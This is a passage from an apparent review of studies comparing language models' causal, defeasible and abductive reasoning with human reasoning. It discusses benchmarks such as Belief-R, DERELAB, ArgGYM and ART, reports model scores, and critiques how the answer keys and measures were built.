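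The published results differ a lot from those in a February 2025 preprint of the same study. For both versions, the table gives the rank correlation between each model's answers and the students'. It also gives the number of imagined situations each model seemed to sample, estimated by fitting the mutation sampler, the account on which people stop the right calculation too early. The students' estimate was 3.7 situations in both versions.

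| Model | Correlation, preprint | Correlation, published | Samples, preprint | Samples, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | 0.68 | 4.3 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.66 | 5.2 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 37.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | 0.76 | 2.9 | 38.6 |

Gemini was the least humanlike model in the preprint and the most humanlike in the published version. In the preprint, GPT-4o and Claude explained away more than the students, and Gemini and GPT-3.5 didn't explain away at all. Dettki and colleagues first concluded that the associative habits that influence people often influence models too, but in the published version they concluded that models were less susceptible to these habits than people. The preprint also reported that the models relied on knowledge of economics or sociology more than the students did, but this difference disappeared in the published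 version.

Gemini Pro's correlation with people changed by 0.39 between the preprint and the published version of the test. The wording of the prompts may explain the change. In the preprint's example, the alternative to high urbanization is low urbanization, whereas in the published example it is normal urbanization. The preprint also doesn't specify which version of Gemini Pro was tested. Because one model's correlation changed this much between two versions of the same test, the small differences between the other models' correlations mean very little.

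Dettki and colleagues also fitted a causal network to each set of answers. The network fitted the answers of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude better (correlations of 0.83 to 0.88) than people's (0.77), which they take as a sign of more accurate causal reasoning. But they fitted each student separately, and one person's eleven slider positions will reflect some carelessness. Answers from a model at temperature 0 don't contain comparable noise, so the network could fit them better even if the model's causal reasoning is no more accurate.

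### More than 20 models, with real words and nonsense

In *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?* (which has also appeared as *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*), Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) repeated the test with more than 20 models. They used the original stories and versions in which random strings replaced the meaningful names, so that a model couldn't answer from what it had read about cities and religion. For example, a model might read that high u8jzPde0Ig causes weak epfJBd0Kh8. They also added irrelevant text to some prompts, either placeholder Latin or sentences from one of the other stories. They asked for each answer both directly and after a chain of thought, which made eight conditions in all.

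Most models explained away more than the students did, and most treated the causes as independent. Models committed more Markov violations when irrelevant text was added, though still fewer than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight conditions, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was much less consistent when it answered directly. Nobody tested people with the nonsense or the irrelevant text, so we can't tell whether the models cope with them better than people would.

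The models' rank correlations with people rose no higher than about 0.85. Even a model with a high correlation can reason very differently from people, because a rank correlation compares only the order of the answers. A model can put the eleven questions in nearly the human order and still explain away several times as much as people do.

For the original stories, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) found that 27 of 30 "agents" explained away, 24 of them more than the students did. Eight showed Markov violations when they answered directly, counting only differences above 5 points, so this human bias is not very rare in models. However, it is hard to generalise from these proportions because some of the agents are the same GPT-5 model with different settings for verbosity and reasoning effort.

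A chain of thought helped the weaker models most. It raised the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers and people's by 0.50, to 0.85. But it slightly reduced explaining away in GPT-4o and o3-mini and made Markov violations worse in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The two later studies measure explaining away by subtracting the rating given when the other cause is present from the rating given when it is absent. They leave out the rating given when the other cause is unknown, which exposed the inconsistency in Claude 3 Opus. A model could therefore score well on the new measure even if no set of probabilities would allow its ratings.

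### Causal strength minus leak

To measure how far a reasoner relies on the causes in the story, Dettki and colleagues fitted the noisy-OR formula to each model's answers and to the students'. They then subtracted the fitted leak from the average fitted strength of the two causes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{m_1 + m_2}{2} - b$$

The lawn example, with strengths of 0.8, scores 0.7 if the leak is 0.1 and 0.4 if the leak is 0.4. The maximum score of 1 means that either cause always produces the effect and nothing else does. Suppose a reasoner with this score gives each cause a prior probability of 0.5. Given the effect, this reasoner is certain of one cause if the other is absent, but gives it a probability of 0.5 if the other is present. The difference is 50 points, compared with 10 for the students.

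Most models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to 1. A few scored lower than the students when answering the original stories directly, but matched them or scored slightly higher with a chain of thought. Dettki reports the two components separately. The agents that explained away strongly and kept the causes independent had leaks of at most 0.1 and strengths of 0.75 to 0.99. Those that violated the Markov condition or explained away weakly had leaks of 0.15 to 0.62 and strengths of 0.25 to 0.82.

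A low score can mean two things, though. One reasoner may think the causes always work but the effect also occurs half the time without them (strength 1, leak 0.5). Another may think the causes work only half the time and nothing else produces the effect (strength 0.5, leak 0). Both score 0.5, but only the first allows for causes the story doesn't mention. With priors of 0.5, the first explains away by 17 points and the second by 40.

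The students' score has a further problem, because the fitted formula assumes that the causes are independent and so cannot reproduce a Markov violation. If an associative habit weakens the students' explaining away, that habit will show up in the fit as a higher leak or weaker causes. Some of their apparent openness to other causes may therefore come from this habit.

### Closer to the norm, or working from a closed list?

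One interpretation of these results is that the models are closer to the norm than people are because they lack the associative bias. Another is that the models treat a short description as a complete list of causes, whereas people leave room for others. Dettki and colleagues see merit in both interpretations and suggest that models could complement people where human biases are unwelcome, but that the models' rule-like reasoning may fail where uncertainty is unavoidable.

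The questions about independence support the first interpretation. The correct pattern of answers doesn't depend on the priors, strengths or leak, and most models show it while the students don't. The prompt in the 2026 study contains a hint, since it says that both causes "can independently bring about" the effect. But that sentence describes how the causes act, not how often they occur together. The example prompt in the 2025 paper doesn't include it, and three of the four models in that paper still treated the causes as independent.

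We can't judge whether people or models are closer to the norm by how much they explain away, because the stories don't determine the correct amount. In the lawn example, the correct difference is 44 points with a leak of 0.1 and 17 points with a leak of 0.4. A model that explains away by 50 points isn't more accurate than one that does so by 20 unless its assumptions about the leak are better justified.

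Those grounds look weak for the sociology story. A society might have high mobility because of good schools or a growing economy, even if it is neither very urban nor unusually irreligious. A reasoner who treats low interest in religion as certain once urbanization turns out to be normal has ignored these other causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed when the story used meaningless strings such as u8jzPde0Ig, which also fits the second interpretation. People who allow for other causes because of what they know about society should allow for fewer of them, or at least different ones, when the story isn't about anything they recognize.

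However, the 2025 prompt includes the instruction to "assume you live in a world that works like this", and then lists two causes. It is reasonable to assume that these are the only causes, as one would in an exam. Dettki notes that the prompts contain no instruction to either ignore or consider unmentioned causes, and that a leak, which allows for such causes, may be appropriate for some tasks.

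The two interpretations are also compatible, because a model may assume that the list is complete and then calculate correctly from that assumption. None of the three studies tested whether the model would drop the assumption. Researchers could do this by adding a sentence saying that many other things also affect mobility and seeing whether the fitted leak rises. If the leak rose, the assumption would be a default that the model can drop, like the assumption that a timetable shows every train. Stenning and van Lambalgen attribute this kind of closed-world reasoning to people in the suppression task, so it would be odd to call it foreign to human thinking.

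### The slider and the temperature

The students' slider started at 50, which could make them look less rule-bound than they were. Their highest and lowest average ratings were 66 points apart, compared with 95 for GPT-4o, 92 for Gemini and 76 for Claude.

If the students had reasoned like someone with a perfect score of 1 and priors of 0.5, but the slider had pulled every answer a third of the way back to 50, their ratings would run from 17 to 83, about the range they actually used. Fitting the answers to the questions about the effect would then give a leak of 0.17 and a strength of 0.8, so the score would drop from 1 to 0.63. Averaging over 48 people who disagree has a similar effect, because the average can be near 0 or 100 only if nearly everyone's answer is.

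The slider could therefore explain much of the difference in scores. But it would still leave a 33-point difference between the two ratings that measure explaining away, whereas the actual difference was about 10 points.

The models' answers have the opposite problem. At temperature 0, a model gives only its top-scoring answer, which can hide a small bias. Suppose a model would answer 50 with probability 0.6 and 70 with probability 0.4 when the other cause is present, and would always answer 50 when it is absent. Its average answers differ by 8 points, which is a Markov violation, but at temperature 0 it answers 50 both times. Dettki and colleagues ran the four models at five temperatures from 0 to 1 but reported only the results for 0.

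### Judging how strong a cause is

Another experiment suggests the temperature can matter. Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues, in *Chain Versus Common Cause*, asked 323 people questions such as how likely it is that more loan defaults lead to more inflation. One group had read only that loan defaults lead to inflation. A second had read about a chain, in which high interest rates lead to defaults, which lead to inflation. A third had read about a common cause, in which defaults lead separately to inflation and to something else. The link from defaults to inflation is the same in all three cases, so the three groups should give the same ratings.

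People rated the link about 7 points higher in the chain than on its own, and about 9 points higher than in the common-cause story. The researchers suggest that people see the middle of a chain as a mechanism, and so as more reliable. The evidence for these differences is fairly weak. Both were statistically significant, but the reported Bayes factors (0.86 and 0.71) slightly favour no difference.

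They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Luminous the same questions, 100 times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. At temperature 0, GPT-4 did not distinguish between the chain and the common cause. Its answers to the two stories differed more as the temperature rose, and all three models were most like people at temperatures between 1.0 and 1.9. On this evidence, a model that looks unbiased at temperature 0 may still have a human bias in the rest of its distribution of answers.

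I would not lean on this too heavily.

The distance measure can't be negative, so widely scattered answers produce some distance by chance alone, and a higher temperature scatters them more. The models' average ratings also form a different pattern from people's. The models rated the chain 68, the common cause 65 and the single link 55, whereas people rated the common cause and the single link about equally. Unlike people, the models seem to have given a higher rating whenever the story mentioned a third event.

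In these stories, the text states that one thing causes another. Carro and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether models infer a cause when the evidence doesn't support one, in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* They used the contingency judgment task, in which people see how often an outcome occurs with and without a possible cause. If 60 of 80 treated patients and 15 of 20 untreated patients recover, the recovery rate is 75% in both groups, so the treatment appears to do nothing. People still often conclude that it works, an error psychologists call the illusion of causality.

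Carro and colleagues wrote 1,000 medical scenarios that gave too little information to establish a causal link, and every model they tested systematically inferred one. They think this supports the view that models reproduce causal language without understanding it. But people tend to make the same error, so the error alone can't show that models lack an understanding that people have. It does show that models can do well on problems with independent causes without doing well on all causal judgments. A model that readily accepts any cause the text names would do badly on these scenarios even though it would do well on Dettki's stories.

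### Rules that need two causes

The noisy-OR formula assumes that each cause can produce the effect alone, but some effects need two causes together. To study how people discover such rules, psychologists use a machine that starts when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. One blicket is enough under an "or" rule, but an "and" rule requires two. Adults who only watch demonstrations tend to assume an "or" rule even when the evidence favours "and", whereas preschool children readily infer the "and" rule.

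*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on model agents, describes an earlier experiment in which language models had the adult bias, reliably inferring "or" rules but failing on "and" rules. The models shared a human error in this experiment, unlike in the collider studies.

Adults may make this error largely because they have to watch rather than experiment. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), adults who chose their own tests did well on "and" rules, and needed relatively few tests because they chose informative ones. Models did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests, and they did worse on "and" rules than the best human explorers, which is a higher standard than the average person. Still, the similarity between models and adults seems to hold mainly when the adults can't experiment.

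### Do models prefer simple explanations?

No published study seems to have given both people and models Lombrozo's alien-disease problems, or similar ones, and varied the probabilities of the diseases. We therefore don't know whether models choose one disease over two as the explanation when two are more probable. The closest test, *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025), scores models against an answer key.

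Sun and Saparov's problems describe an invented world of categories, with names such as "wumpus", and leave out some of the facts. The model has to supply hypotheses that explain a set of observations. In their example with real animals, we observe that some rats and squirrels are mammals, and we know that rats and squirrels are rodents. The expected answer is "all rodents are mammals". A model that proposes "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" also explains all the observations, but it uses two hypotheses when one is enough.

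They score the quality of a set of hypotheses by counting how often each one helps to explain an observation:

$$q = \frac{\text{average uses per proposed hypothesis}}{\text{average uses per hypothesis in the key}}$$

In the paper's example, the answer key has three hypotheses, each used three times, for an average of 3. A model that splits the rule about rodents and adds an unnecessary one about cats has five hypotheses, used ten times in total. Its average is 2, so its quality is 2/3, or 0.67. A set of hypotheses that fails to explain all the observations scores 0.

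All seven models were right more than 80% of the time on the simplest problems, which had one missing fact and a shallow hierarchy of categories. When several facts were missing, adding one level to the hierarchy reduced the accuracy of every model except GPT-4o to below 50%. In at least 20% of problems set in larger worlds, the models still found hypotheses that explained every observation, but these were rarely the simplest ones. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 70B, but their explanations were not always the simplest either. Common mistakes included reversing a rule ("all mammals are cats") and offering an observation as its own explanation.

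Sun and Saparov conclude that models can't match "human-level parsimony", but they give no human scores on these problems. Their standard of simplicity is also debatable. If all rodents are mammals, then all rats and all squirrels are too, so the general rule can't be more probable than the two narrower ones together. The general rule is the better guess only because the researchers built the problems by removing single facts from a tidy hierarchy. A model that stops at rats and squirrels may be cautious about unobserved rodents, which is different from preferring two diseases to one as an explanation.

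No study seems to have given people and models the same latent-scope problems either. The collider results suggest that a model that treats a description as complete could assume that an unmentioned blood abnormality is absent, and so prefer the disease that causes only a fever, as people do. If the prompt said that nobody had tested the blood, a model that reasons well should no longer have this preference.

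## Do models withdraw a conclusion when they should? Tests with an answer key

The most direct way to test defeasible inference is to let a model draw a conclusion, give it new information and see whether the conclusion changes. Researchers usually don't test people, but score the model's answers against a key, which may come from annotators, logicians or a computer program. The source of the key affects what a low score means, because people often disagree with logicians about when to give up a conclusion.

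### The library problem as a test for models

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) turns Byrne's suppression task into a test called Belief-R. A model first reads two premises, such as Byrne's conditional about the essay and the fact that the student has one to finish, and chooses between the same three answers as Byrne's participants. It then gets the question again with a third premise. If that premise brings a disabler to mind ("if the library stays open, she will study late"), the model should switch to "may or may not". If the premise only offers an alternative reason to study, such as textbooks to read, the model should keep its first answer.

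GPT-4 wrote the premises using a database of everyday causes and effects. Five people then answered each modus ponens problem, and Wilie and colleagues kept only the problems on which at least four of the five agreed, about 65% of the total. They derived the key for the modus tollens problems from the same answers, so nobody answered those directly. This left 1,744 problems with three premises, and a model should withdraw the first conclusion in 1,074 of them and keep it in 670. A wrong answer on a modus ponens problem therefore differs from what most people said, though the test includes only problems on which people rarely disagreed.

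The test covered about 30 models. Most of those with more than six billion parameters did well on the two-premise problems, but many almost never changed their answer when the third premise meant they should. The largest models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, revised their answers more often. However, the models that revised well often also changed their answer when the third premise was only an alternative and they should have kept it. On modus tollens problems, models changed their answers more often, both when they should have and when they shouldn't have. This looks more like uncertainty about a harder inference than recognition of a disabler. Asking for a chain of thought made little difference.

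The main score averages accuracy on problems where the model should revise its conclusion and problems where it should keep it. The best models scored about 50%, about the same as a model that never revises anything, which would get 0% on the first kind and 100% on the second.

Newer models score no better. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve configurations of recent open-weight models from the Gemma 4, GPT-OSS and Qwen families on part of Belief-R. They scored between 48.2% and 50.6%, and all but the smallest Gemma made the required revision less than 6% of the time. In Byrne's experiment, by contrast, only 38% of people still drew the modus ponens inference after reading about the library's opening hours.

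### Noticing an exception and acting on it

The models may be interpreting the question more strictly than people do. The library example asks what "necessarily had to follow" if the premises are true. In classical logic, the third premise doesn't change what follows, so a model that still concludes "she will study late" is correct by that standard but is marked wrong. But Byrne's question had the same wording, so a stricter interpretation would still be a difference between models and people.

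Another kind of test suggests that the same models can recognize when a fact counts against a conclusion. In defeasible natural language inference, a model receives a situation and a tentative conclusion, then classifies a new fact as strengthening or weakening that conclusion. For instance, two people in white coats standing by a hospital bed are probably doctors, but a film camera in the corner makes this less likely. Crowd workers wrote the strengthening and weakening facts for the best-known dataset, so its answer key comes from people. The twelve configurations scored between 76% and 90% on a sample of this dataset.

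The contrast is sharpest within a single model. On the complete test sets, Deveci and colleagues found that the small Qwen3.5-4B judged strengthening and weakening correctly 82% of the time, but made only 2.4% of the revisions that Belief-R requires. Belief-R is harder because the model has to think of the closed library by itself and then decide that a mere possibility is enough to give up a conclusion. The scores don't show which of these steps fails.

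A 2025 test called RULEBREAKERS uses arguments whose logical form conflicts more starkly with what people know. For example, the premises "If Anna is in France, she is not in Paris" and "Anna is in Paris" entail, by modus tollens, that Anna is not in France. Anyone who knows that Paris is in France will reject this conclusion and start to doubt the first premise. The test counts such conclusions as wrong because its answer key is based on what psychological research suggests people would accept. Most of the seven models tested, including GPT-4o, had mediocre accuracy and tended to apply the logical rule too rigidly, though a key based on classical logic would have marked many of their wrong answers as correct.

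### A conversation about a zibber

Problems about libraries and Paris mix reasoning with general knowledge. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) avoids this by giving the objects invented names. A program generates conversations in which facts arrive one at a time, and it computes the correct answer after each fact. The main test has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions. Some are about chains of default rules, and others are about categories that pass properties on to subcategories.

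The following conversation is a made-up example of the same kind. The model is first given the facts that the zibber is a tool, that tools are generally made of titanium, that titanium objects are generally light, and that light objects are generally used by climbers. After each fact, it is asked whether the information so far supports the hypothesis that climbers use the zibber, and how the latest fact affected that support.

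| New fact | Is the hypothesis supported? | Effect of the new fact |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Yes | |
| The zibber is made of titanium | Yes | Strengthens |
| The zibber is blue | Yes | None |
| The zibber is not light | No | Weakens |
| The zibber is an exception to the rule about light objects and climbers | No | None |

The last fact sounds negative, but it has nothing to weaken because the chain from tools to climbers is already broken. Llama 3.1 70B still answered "weakens" in 84% of such cases. In other conversations, two experts disagree, and the model has to accept the more reliable expert's claim.

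The program produces the entire answer key by following a formal theory of inheritance. Direct information about an object overrides inherited information, and a rule for a narrower class overrides a rule for a broader one. If two rules conflict and neither covers a narrower class, the answer is "unknown". Sadhu and colleagues did not test people, and they say that human answers might differ from the program's.

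To look for confirmation bias, they took the moments at which a model's latest answer was "yes" and compared what happened next:

$$\text{bias gap} = \text{accuracy after confirming facts} - \text{accuracy after disconfirming facts}$$

The table gives results for six of the ten configurations in the conversations about default rules. The last column shows how often the model correctly identified a disconfirming fact as weakening the hypothesis.

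| Model | Correct after confirming facts | Correct after disconfirming facts | Bias gap (points) | Said "weakens" after disconfirming facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 94 | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 67 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 67 | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 55 | 85.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 9 | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-32B with thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 1 | 70.8% |

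Letting Qwen3-32B think before answering almost removed its gap. GPT-5.1 had by far the largest gap, so newer models did not always have smaller gaps than older ones. But the recent Gemma 4 12B averaged 78% accuracy over the whole test, compared with 53% for Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model almost six times its size.

"Confirmation bias" may be too strong a name for the gap. After a confirming fact the right answer is still "yes", so a model that just repeated its last answer would get every confirming case right and every disconfirming case wrong. This would produce a 100-point gap without any bias toward the hypothesis. Sadhu and colleagues could have checked this with cases in which the model had said "no" and a new fact made "yes" correct, but they left those cases out of the analysis.

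### Did the models know better?

The last column of the table seems to show models that identify a fact as weakening a conclusion but keep the conclusion anyway. GPT-5-mini is the most extreme case. It labelled 95% of disconfirming facts as weakening but gave the correct new answer only 20% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues describe such a model as knowing the answer but not giving it.

Another of their figures casts doubt on this for GPT-5-mini. When the correct answer had changed by the end of a conversation, GPT-5-mini wrongly ended on its first answer only 2% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1. If GPT-5-mini had kept insisting on "yes", its rate should have been higher. It may often have moved to "unknown", which the program marks as wrong when a chain breaks.

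"Unknown" would be a sensible answer about the zibber. The rule is that climbers generally use light objects. It doesn't cover heavy ones, so inferring that climbers don't use the zibber comes close to denying the antecedent. The right answer depends largely on whether "no" means that the hypothesis is false or only that nothing supports it any more. In the conversations about categories, the instructions specify when to answer "no", and GPT-5-mini answered correctly after 99.7% of disconfirming facts.

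The order of the two questions also matters. A model that has just answered "no" can infer from that answer that the last fact weakened the hypothesis, so its second answer may not show that it recognised the effect independently. Sadhu and colleagues reran six models with the question about the fact's effect first. Five became worse at recognising weakening facts, and Gemma 4 31B fell from 97% to 26%. The bias gap stayed about the same or grew. They did not rerun GPT-5-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, the two models with the most striking mismatch between their answers.

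### When a conclusion loses one of its supports

A conclusion can still be justified after one of the reasons for it is withdrawn. If someone infers rain from wet grass and a weather report, and the report turns out to be for another town, the wet grass is still evidence of rain. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether models take such remaining support into account.

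In their simplest problem, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has, the one with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The researchers then tell it to withdraw the statement that B has priority, and they ask again. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In a matching problem, another candidate scores higher than B, so the answer should change.

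They also adapted three older sets of problems. bAbI involves keeping track of changing situations, while FOLIO and ProofWriter involve logical inference. Each answer key follows from the facts and rules that remain. The table gives the average accuracy of ten open-weight models, first when they answered directly and then when they wrote a short chain of thought after the withdrawal.

| Problems | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change |
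|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7%, then 74.5% | 93.1%, then 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5%, then 79.8% | 56.4%, then 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9%, then 53.5% | 81.3%, then 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6%, then 41.2% | 42.3%, then 58.4% |

The first row is the easiest to interpret because every model began with the right answer. When answering directly, the models abandoned a correct choice more than half of the time, although the task only required comparing three numbers. The figures for FOLIO and ProofWriter are harder to interpret because many answers were already wrong before anything was withdrawn.

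The mistake can come from treating "no longer has priority" as "is no longer eligible". In some of the written reasoning, the model dropped a candidate that had lost priority and compared only the other two. Reminding models to consider the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only about 3 points on average on problems where the answer should not change. Training on similar examples helped much more, but mainly on the type of problem used in training.

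People might make this mistake too. Someone who hears "Withdraw the statement that B has priority" and then the same question again could reasonably suspect that the questioner wants a different answer. Park and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know how many would still answer B.

The error is the opposite of the one in the zibber conversations, where most models gave up a conclusion too rarely. Both studies tested Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation. The wording may be part of it. "Withdraw" strongly hints that a conclusion should be dropped, whereas "the zibber is not light" is one more fact in a list. If models respond to such hints more than to the evidence, they will keep conclusions too long in the zibber conversations and drop them too soon in the other test.

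### Problems with every exception written out

ArgGYM, the main test in the study by Deveci and colleagues, consists of 1,440 self-contained problems, almost all in symbolic notation, about arguments that attack one another. An argument links premises to a conclusion through rules. Another argument can attack it by denying a premise, by supporting the opposite conclusion, or by showing that one of the rules doesn't apply in this case. Whether an attack succeeds can depend on which rules and premises have higher priority.

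A defeated conclusion can also become justified again. Suppose someone infers from wet grass that it rained, and then a neighbour says the sprinkler was on, which undermines the inference. If the neighbour turns out to have been thinking of the day before, the objection fails and the inference to rain stands again. In ArgGYM, many such arguments may interact, and one new fact can change the status of several conclusions.

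A program computes the key, and Deveci and colleagues checked its results with a second program that other researchers had written. But the key also depends on which convention is used to resolve conflicts between arguments. Logicians may compare the last uncertain rules used in each argument, or the weakest parts anywhere in each. Each ArgGYM problem fixes one convention. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 93% of the problems that used the first convention and 72% of those that used the second, though this comparison is rough because the two sets contain different problems.

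One of the twelve tasks comes close to testing whether a model withdraws a conclusion when it should. The model receives a set of arguments and a change to that set, and must list every claim whose status changes, along with its new status. The table compares each model's success on this task with its success on the whole test, using the setting where it did best overall.

| Model | All tasks | Predicting what an update changes |
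|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 63% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29% | 5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27% | 7% |

Gemini models have improved quickly. The low scores further down are partly due to strict marking, since one wrong claim makes the whole answer wrong. On a related task, in which the model determines the status of several claims, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned 90% with partial credit but got only 34% of the answers completely right. In a sample of 11,671 failed answers to the analysis tasks, 83% contained at least one wrong judgment, and only six had the right content in the wrong format.

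Deveci and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on new problems of this kind, with the program's verdicts as the reward. Its success rate on unseen problems rose from 20% to 53%. Most of the improvement came from tasks in which the model must change a set of arguments so that a particular claim wins or loses. Its success rate at predicting what an update changes rose only from 2% to 13%.

The training did not improve the model's performance on Belief-R, where it made 2.4% of the required revisions before training and 1.6% after. Yet even before training, the same model was right 93% of the time on another test, in which contradictions come with stated priorities for settling them. It can handle exceptions that the text states explicitly. In Belief-R the exception is only implied, and the reader has to interpret the second "if" as a requirement. Stenning and van Lambalgen emphasise this step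 of interpretation, and models that master the formal rules could still differ from people in how they carry it out.

### Penguins and Quakers

Default rules such as "birds fly" lie between these extremes, because they allow exceptions without listing them. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning with such rules, using expert judgments as the answer key. They treat 15 of the patterns as uncontroversial. They wrote one example of each pattern by hand and used Claude 2 to help produce 19 more.

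In the penguin pattern (the Tweety case), the premises also state that all penguins are birds. A model that applied every rule whose condition is met would conclude both that Tweety flies and that Tweety doesn't. To get the expected answer, it has to use the extra premise, which shows that the rule about penguins is more specific.

A weaker version replaces "all" with another default. Adults are employed, college students are not employed, college students are adults, and Sam is both a college student and an adult. The expected conclusion is that Sam is not employed. This is less secure than the conclusion about Tweety because some college students are not yet adults, so college students are not strictly a subclass of adults.

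Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, and the generalizations about the two groups conflict, so one can't conclude whether he is a pacifist. Kirkpatrick and Sterken ask yes-or-no questions, so the expected answer to whether one can infer that Nixon is a pacifist is "no", which doesn't mean that he isn't one. A model that takes "no" as a claim about Nixon could get the right answer for the wrong reason, or the wrong answer despite reasoning well.

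An extended version of the pattern does have a conclusion. Quakers are doves, Republicans are hawks, and both doves and hawks are politically active, so the experts infer that Nixon is politically active. A reasoner who refuses to call him either a dove or a hawk can't reach this conclusion by following a single chain of rules. The reasoner has to see that both chains lead to it, so it doesn't matter which one is right.

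Some of the strongest models did well on most of the patterns, but results varied widely between models and types of prompt. Worked examples helped some models a little, but a chain of thought often lowered accuracy. Among models that had scored above 75% without a chain of thought, adding one lowered accuracy at temperature 0 by an average of 11 percentage points. This effect varied greatly between models, with a standard deviation of almost 16 points.

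Most of the models also failed to separate defeasible from deductive inference. A model that answers that "Tweety flies" follows deductively from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" may have ignored the word "deductively", or it may have treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly". The second mistake would be serious in the penguin problem, because if all birds fly, the premises about penguins contradict the others instead of describing an exception.

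### Agreeing with the specialists

Deveci and colleagues tested newer models on another test with explicit default rules. Ten of their twelve configurations scored between 91% and 99%, but the two smallest Gemma 4 models scored only 35% and 40%, so not all recent models do well on this test.

A higher score on such a test can mean that a model reasons less like people do. On one type of problem with several default rules, Elio and Pelletier's participants applied the default only 44% of the time. Qwen3.5-4B's answers matched the key on 77.5% of 80 yes-or-no questions about problems with several defaults. The two percentages measure slightly different things, because the key's answer can also be "no", which doesn't apply the default. Still, they suggest that even a small recent model may follow the specialists more closely than people do.

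Very low scores can be just as hard to interpret. Deveci and colleagues also tested how subclasses inherit properties, using an answer key that a program had generated from a linguistic theory of sentences like "birds fly". Qwen3.5-4B scored at least 92% on four types of problem and 5% on the fifth. Guessing would score higher than 5%, so the model seems to have followed a consistent rule that conflicts with the key. The smallest Gemma, which came last of the twelve models on ArgGYM, had the highest overall score on this test. Without human answers to the fifth type of problem, we can't say whether the more capable models were reasoning badly or reading the sentences as people would.

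## Do models find the best explanation? Tests with an answer key

Published scores for abduction in language models range from zero to 100%. They can support the view that models are poor at finding explanations or the view that models are better at it than doctors. Much of the spread comes from differences between the tests. Not all of them supply the possible explanations, and only a few let the model look for more evidence before it answers.

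### What happened between two observations

*Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula et al., 2020) introduced the best-known test, a collection of story problems called ART. Each problem gives two observations, and the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains how the first led to the second. For example, Jenny leaves a window slightly open when she goes to work and comes home to find her house in a mess. The expected explanation is that a thief broke in.

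The observations are the first and last sentences of existing five-sentence stories. Crowd workers wrote sentences that plausibly connect the two. Workers then made implausible versions by changing only a few words, so that right and wrong answers would look alike.

Writers still leave clues to the right answer. If the wrong answers contained more negative words than the right ones, a model could learn to choose correctly without reading the observations. To remove such clues, the researchers collected several hypotheses of each kind for a story, trained a language model to tell them apart, and kept a pair that was hard for this model. This filtering can also favour pairs in which both hypotheses are reasonable, but people chose the expected hypothesis 91.4% of the time, so this can't have happened very often. The best model in 2020 scored 68.9%; guessing would score 50%.

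That gap has nearly closed. Salimi and colleagues ran eleven models on ART and other tests for their survey, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 both scored 87.2%.

### One pair of sentences, two questions

*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compares abduction with deduction by asking models two questions about the same sentences. The sentences are a general rule and a fact about some particular things. In the deduction task, the model must say what follows from them. In the abduction task, it must choose the hypothesis that explains the fact, and is told that the fact should follow logically from the rule and the hypothesis together. The table shows two of the eight patterns.

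| Rule | Fact | What follows? | What explains the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All things that are sold at the shop are waterproof | These shoes are waterproof | Neither option | They are sold at the shop |
| All things that are waterproof are sold at the shop | These shoes are waterproof | They are sold at the shop | Neither option |

The two options are that the shoes are sold at the shop and that they are not. In the first row, the expected explanation affirms the consequent, which is a mistake in the deduction task. In each of the eight patterns, the expected answer is "neither" in one task and a hypothesis or conclusion in the other. With 27 sets of terms, the patterns made 216 problems for each task.

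| Model | Abduction, no examples | Abduction, eight examples | Deduction, no examples | Deduction, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 29% | 72% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 29% | 44% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37% | 75% | 53% | 85% |

A model that always answered "neither" would score 50% on both tasks, and only one of the eight abduction scores is higher than that. Without examples, GPT-4 answered "neither" on none of the 108 abduction problems where that was the right answer. On all 27 problems like the one in the second row, it chose the conclusion that follows deductively. Given the rule, that conclusion must be true, but it isn't an explanation, because being on sale doesn't make shoes waterproof. GPT-4 may sometimes have done deduction, the more familiar task, instead of abduction, but its answers matched the deduction key only 52%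 of the time.

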